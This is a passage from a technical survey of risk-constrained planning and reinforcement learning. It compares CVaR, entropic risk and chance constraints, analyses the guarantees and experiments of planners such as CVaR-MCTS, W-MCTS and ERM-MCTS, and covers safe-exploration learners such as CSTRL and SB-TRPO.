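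Most recent work on learned trade-offs uses a different approach. *MO-Playground* (2026), which works with simulated robots, trains a network that takes one weight per objective and outputs the parameters of a policy suited to those weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) and *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) belong to the same line of research.

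Weights have the same drawback as a fixed penalty. To get a 1% failure rate in the two-action example, a user would have to find the weight at which the best policy switches from always safe to always risky, and then mix the two policies. This repeats CC-POMCP's search for λ, although with a trained network each trial would take little computation.

*MoFlow* comes closer to T-UCT's tree search. To design workflows for AI agents, it extends the convex-hull search of Painter and colleagues with a language model that proposes actions and carries them out. It looks for a set of good trade-offs, with no limit on any objective. A review of constrained tree search in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists T-UCT but no successor with a learned curve, and none seems to have appeared by October 2026.

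Such a successor would have to handle the selection bias that affects safety critics. Pruning keeps the vertices that look best, so it favours those whose cost the network has underestimated or whose reward it has overestimated. If the network estimated the risky vertex of the two-action example as (0.02, 10) instead of (0.04, 10), T-UCT would play the risky action half the time and fail in 2% of runs. Its threshold updates would not detect the error, because both of their guarantees are relative to the estimated curve.

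## Limits on rare, severe outcomes, and what has been proved, 2025–2026

Threshold UCT limits expected total cost, which is the wrong limit for a user who can afford many small losses but not a single large one. For example, suppose a delivery drone has two possible plans, with damage measured in thousands of dollars. Plan A scrapes a rotor in every run, at a cost of 1. Plan B destroys something worth 100 in one run out of 100 and does no damage in the rest. Both plans have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the constraint in a CMDP with Δ = 1, and plan B is the better solution if it earns even slightly more reward.

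A chance constraint rules out plan B if the user has defined a loss of 100 as a failure, but it then counts losses of 100 and 10,000 equally as failures.

### Two measures of the tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst runs. The user picks a level α, such as 0.9, and CVaR averages over the worst 10%. Formally, for a random cost $Z$,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

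The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost that a fraction α of runs don't exceed. The worst 10% of plan B's runs are the 1% that end in disaster and another 9% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 0)/0.1 = 10.

Entropic risk uses all the runs but gives high costs extra weight:

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big].$$

As β approaches 0, this becomes the expected cost, and as β grows it approaches the highest possible cost.

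| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.99 | 1 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 1 | 54 |

CVaR is easier to explain to the person who sets the limit. The right β depends on the unit of cost, so a user who switches from thousands of dollars to dollars has to divide β by 1,000.

Neither measure adds anything to a limit on the probability of failure when a run can only fail or not fail. If failure has cost 1 and probability $p \le 0.1$, the CVaR at α = 0.9 is $10p$, so a 1% limit on failures is the same as a CVaR limit of 0.1. Tail measures are useful when some failures are much worse than others.

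### A tree search with a CVaR limit

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, built a planner that maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of total cost at or below Δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a statement holds up to a small error with high probability. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, gives every node $s$ its own multiplier $\lambda_s$ and remaining budget $B_s$, and follows the action that maximises

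$$Q(s,a) + k_R\,e(s,a) - \lambda_s\big(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a) + k_C\,e(s,a) - B_s\big), \qquad e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}.$$

The hat marks an estimate from the simulations so far, and $k_R$ and $k_C$ are constants. After each simulation the planner updates

$$\lambda_s \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_s + \eta_t\,(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha - B_s)\}, \qquad B_s \leftarrow B_s - \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a),$$

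where $\eta_t$ is a step size. The first update is CC-POMCP's dual ascent with CVaR in place of expected cost.

The second update can't be right as printed. With a limit of 5 and a plan whose CVaR is 4, the root's budget would fall to 1 after one simulation and −3 after two, and $\lambda_s$ would then keep rising even though the plan meets the limit. The proofs assume that $B_s$ depends only on the costs between the root and $s$, so an implementer should probably subtract those costs instead.

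The two exploration terms also oppose each other. A rarely tried action gets a bonus for its uncertain reward and a penalty for its uncertain risk. Once $\lambda_s$ exceeds $k_R/k_C$, the penalty outweighs the bonus, and the search starts to avoid the actions it has tried least.

A more basic problem is that a mixture of two plans can have a higher CVaR than either plan, which can't happen with expected cost. Suppose plan X always costs 1, and plan Y costs 10 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.9, both have a CVaR of 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin between them, the worst 10% of all runs contains 0.5% that cost 10 and 9.5% that cost 1, for a CVaR of 1.45. Under a limit of 1, both plans are acceptable but the mixture is not. In a CMDP, the dual problem has the same optimum as the constrained one because mixing acceptable policies is always acceptable. Without that property, the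 best multiplier may not lead to the best acceptable policy, or even to an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues argue that their multipliers converge to the dual optimum, which doesn't rule this out.

### What the guarantee covers

The safety theorem assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, that $k_C = \sqrt{2}$, and that the estimated CVaR is at or below Δ. It then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true CVaR is at most $\Delta + \varepsilon$ once every internal node has at least

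$$N = \frac{4}{(1-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

visits, where $K$ is the number of cost limits. With one limit, α = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 148,000 visits to every node. With α = 0.99, it is nearly 15 million. The proof also rescales the total cost of a run to lie between 0 and 1, so in a run of 20 steps an error of 0.1 means 2 units of cost.

The proof treats the simulated costs as independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable for repeated runs of a fixed policy, but below a node in a growing tree the policy keeps changing, and each choice depends on earlier results. The proof also sets $N$, the number of samples, equal to $H$, the number of steps in a run, although the two are unrelated. Runs in the experiments had 20 or 25 steps.

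Another theorem shows that, after $T$ simulations, the total reward the search loses compared with the best acceptable policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T \ln T}$. A search that breaks the limit may earn more reward than that policy, so a small loss is not evidence that the search stays within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues' second planner, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the estimated cost distribution. It considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the estimate and uses the highest CVaR among them. This distance is the least average movement of probability that turns one distribution into another. For costs between 0 and 1, the worst case is at most

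$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where the user sets $\varepsilon_0$. With α = 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the added margin is 1 after 100 visits, which is the whole range of possible costs, and 0.1 after 10,000. The margin is the same for every action at a node, so it can't change their order while $\lambda_s$ stays the same. It can make the search more cautious only by raising $\lambda_s$.

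If the estimate plus the margin is at or below Δ, the theorem for W-MCTS puts the probability that the true CVaR meets the limit at

$$1 - \frac{2}{T^2} - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$$

or more. The last term doesn't shrink with more search. At $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ the guarantee never exceeds 73%, and below about 0.59 it is negative and therefore empty. A guarantee of 95% needs $\varepsilon_0$ of about 1.36, and it then takes some 18,500 visits to bring the margin down to 0.1. The experiments, according to the paper, did not use knowledge of $\varepsilon_0$.

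### Driving tests without a trade-off

In a grid with hazardous cells, both planners brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, while plain MCTS never did. The main comparison used four simulated driving tasks with 20 steps per run and 30 runs per method. The ranking below is from the highway task and was the same in the other three.

| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.9 |
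|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| Constrained MCTS baseline | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

In every row, reward and average cost add up to almost exactly 1, and in the other three tasks the sums lie between 0.98 and 1.00. Lower cost therefore meant higher reward, so the tests involved no trade-off between the two. Even plain MCTS, which only maximises reward, should have chosen the safe behaviour, so its poor score suggests a weak search.

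It is also unclear whether any method met the limit, Δ, which was 0.2 per step, or 4 for a whole run. If the table gives totals, every method was far below the limit, including plain MCTS. If it gives averages per step, even W-MCTS exceeded 0.2 in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not include Threshold UCT in the comparison.

### Why entropic risk fits a tree

A tree search works backwards, calculating the value of a node from the values of its children. This can't be done with CVaR. Suppose a chance event leads half the time to a state with no cost and half the time to a state where the agent follows plan X or plan Y. The two children have CVaRs of 0 and 1 under either plan, but the parent's CVaR is 1 under plan X, where half of all runs cost 1, and 0.5 under plan Y, where 0.5% of all runs cost 10.

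The usual remedy starts from another formula for the same quantity:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_v \Big\{ v + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-v,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed $v$, the planner minimises the expected amount by which total cost exceeds $v$. Ordinary methods can do this if the state includes the cost so far, but that makes the state space larger, and the planner must also find the right $v$.

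Entropic risk avoids both complications because the exponential of a sum is a product. A known immediate cost $c$ simply adds to the risk, $\text{ERM}_\beta(c+Z) = c + \text{ERM}_\beta(Z)$, and chance events combine through the children's values alone. If a fair coin decides between plan A and plan B from the drone example, then with β = 0.1 the parent's risk is

$$10\,\ln\!\big(0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 1} + 0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 54}\big) \approx 47,$$

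the same as a direct calculation from all the possible costs. With discounting, the recursion for the lowest achievable risk at step $h$ is

$$V_h(s) = \min_a \text{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^h}\big(c_h(s,a) + \gamma V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* builds a planner called ERM-MCTS on this recursion. The planner stores a list of the total costs that followed each action at each node, and picks the action with the lowest estimated entropic risk minus an exploration bonus. This problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state and the step number.

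ERM-MCTS minimises entropic risk without setting a limit, and β works like a fixed penalty that makes the agent more cautious. If the drone's only alternative to plan B is a plan that always loses 60, then at β = 0.1 the agent takes plan B, because its entropic risk is 54 rather than 60. The agent makes this choice even if the user would never accept a loss of 100.

The main theorem covers discrete states and actions, bounded costs and runs of fixed length. It proves that the estimated risk at the root converges to the lowest achievable risk, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations. The probability of a large error falls at a polynomial rate, more slowly than the exponential rate that independent samples would give. The constants can be enormous, since even for a single decision with costs between $-R$ and $R$, the bound on the average error contains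 the factor $e^{2\beta R}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $\beta = 25$ and $R = 1$.

In its largest test, a robot packed five grocery items into bags, trying to use few bags without crushing or spilling anything. Over 500 episodes with 5,000 simulations per decision, accidents fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. An older method that adds the accumulated cost to the state had 40 and 5 accidents at the same settings, so the recursion had no visible safety advantage. On two small problems, ERM-MCTS came close to the exact optimum in 18 of 19 settings. These experiments used a fixed value of 0.3 in the exploration bonus instead of the theorem's constants.

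The paper also notes that Zhang and colleagues' 2025 analysis covers one node and then sums over the tree, whereas the paper's own proof works up from the leaves and allows the costs below each node to change while the search is still learning. It reports an objection that the original proof for UCT wrongly assumed independent simulations, and that searches with logarithmic bonuses such as $\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$ don't have the exponential guarantees once claimed for them. ERM-MCTS therefore uses a larger bonus, proportional to $\sqrt{\sqrt{N(s)}/N(s,a)}$. The objection also applies to CVaR-MCTS, which has logarithmic bonuses and a proof that assumes independent samples, though the paper doesn't make this point.

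### Which guarantees would survive a neural network

| Planner | What the proof gives | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RAMCP | Failure probability at most max(u, Δ), however short the search | Exact probabilities, finite runs |
| Threshold UCT | Expected cost at most Δ + ε after enough simulations | Accurate simulator, finite runs |
| CVaR-MCTS | CVaR at most Δ + ε with high probability | Independent samples at every node |
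| ERM-MCTS | Convergence to the lowest entropic risk, with no limit | Accurate simulator, finite runs |
| RAlph, ConstrainedZero | No bound on the failure rate | – |

ConstrainedZero is in the last row because its conformal update bounds only how often estimates inside the search exceed a threshold. None of the proofs in the table covers the case where the simulator differs from the real world.

RAMCP's guarantee still holds if a neural network is used only to suggest which branches to try first, because RAMCP calculates its bound $u$ from the histories it has found, regardless of how it found them. The guarantee is lost if the network is instead used to estimate the risk of unexplored branches, because RAMCP's proof counts those branches as certain failures.

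Threshold UCT uses rollouts only for initial estimates at new leaves. Its theorem describes the limit in which the search has explored every history to the end and replaced all these estimates, so using a network to make them would cause no lasting error. But a practical search stops long before that limit, and then the theorem guarantees nothing, with or without a network. ERM-MCTS runs every simulation to the last step. If it stopped early and used a network's prediction instead, any error in the prediction would remain in the average.

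A weaker guarantee is still possible. For both expected cost and entropic risk, if every leaf value is wrong by at most $e$ and the search below the root is otherwise exact, the root value is also wrong by at most $e$. An agent with a 1% limit and a network that never errs by more than half a percentage point could therefore plan with Δ = 0.5%. The difficulty is that this error bound must hold at every leaf, because a search tends to pick out the network's largest underestimates of risk.

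For CVaR, a network would have to predict a distribution of costs at each leaf, because a single predicted cost isn't enough to reconstruct the tail. Zhang and colleagues name such distributional models as future work.

For now, the most dependable evidence about a learned agent comes from testing it after training and counting its failures. This works for any neural network or search method, if the test conditions match those in which the agent will be used.

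### Staying within the limit while learning

These results apply only to the finished policy. The AlphaZero-style learners break their limits freely during training. MuZero-RC produces oversized video files until it learns not to, and C-MCTS can't train its safety critic without runs that exceed the limit. This does no harm in a simulator, but when a robot learns in a real warehouse, its crashes can't be undone.

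Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can stay within its limits in every episode. Their learner, CSTRL, balances several rewards and does no tree search, but its safety mechanism doesn't require more than one reward. CSTRL is given one strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost, $c_0 < \Delta$, but not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs.

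Before each episode, CSTRL computes a promising candidate policy from its data. It then calculates a pessimistic bound $u$ on the candidate's expected cost, using the worst model that still fits the data. If $u$ is above Δ, it tosses a weighted coin and runs the candidate for the whole episode with probability

$$\frac{\Delta - c_0}{u - c_0},$$

and the safe policy otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most Δ. A limit on failures fits the framework if the designer treats failure as absorbing and charges a cost of 1 for being in a failure state at the last step. With Δ = 1% and a safe policy that fails in 0.2% of runs, the learner gradually shifts to the candidate as its data improve:

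| Pessimistic bound on the candidate's failure rate | Share of episodes with the candidate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 100% |

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning and the final policy all meet the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, though accidents can still happen. In the first row of the table, the candidate might crash every time it runs, and the overall rate stays at 1% only because the learner rarely runs it.

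The drawback is slow learning. The gap to the best reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, but the main term in the bound contains the factor $1/(\Delta - c_0)^2$, which is 15,625 in this example. The theory also requires finitely many states and actions, and the paper has no experiments.

Li and colleagues then drop their assumptions one by one. If the learner is given the safe policy but not its cost, it first runs that policy until it has a reliable estimate of the cost, still without breaking the limit. With the numbers above, a planned total of 10 million episodes and 95% confidence, this phase could take up to 2.6 million episodes. If the learner is given no safe policy, and a strictly safe one is only assumed to exist, it has to find one by trial and error. It may break the limit during this phase but not afterwards, so the bound on total violation doesn't keep growing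 with the number of episodes. The bound can still be very large, because it grows with the size of the problem and with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit.

SOOPER, the continuous-control learner, also needs a known safe policy, but it can switch to that policy partway through an episode, whereas CSTRL uses one policy for the whole episode. An AlphaZero-style learner could use either scheme only if it had a bound on its own failure rate that holds before it tries a new policy. A failure head doesn't provide such a bound.

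### When the limit is zero

When costs can't be negative and the limit is zero, the choice of risk measure doesn't matter. An expected cost, a CVaR or an entropic risk of zero all mean that the agent never incurs any cost. This holds even with discounting, because a late failure still makes the discounted cost greater than zero.

CSTRL's method fails in this case because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero, which leaves no margin for experiments. With $\Delta = c_0 = 0$, the formula gives the candidate a probability of zero as long as the candidate's pessimistic bound is positive. A learner that may take no risk can try a new action only if it already knows the action is safe, for example from a shield based on a correct model.

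In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for zero cost in the finished policy, arguing that a positive threshold makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe. They explicitly set aside safe exploration, assuming training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Their method updates a policy network in small steps, without tree search. At each step, it calculates how far the expected cost could fall, requires a fixed share of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. If the expected cost is 10 and could fall to 6 at the lowest, a share of 75% requires a new cost of at most 7.

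Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the highest achievable at that cost. The network version has only a local guarantee, which assumes exact gradients. They trained it for 20 million time steps on each of seven simulated robot tasks. The share of episodes without a violation was 98% to 100% on three tasks and 66% to 79% on the other four.

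CPO, an older method, was safer on the two hardest tasks, with 82% and 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average reward there was negative. Even an agent trained for zero cost can violate its constraint in a third of its episodes. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding separate safeguards when the agent is deployed.
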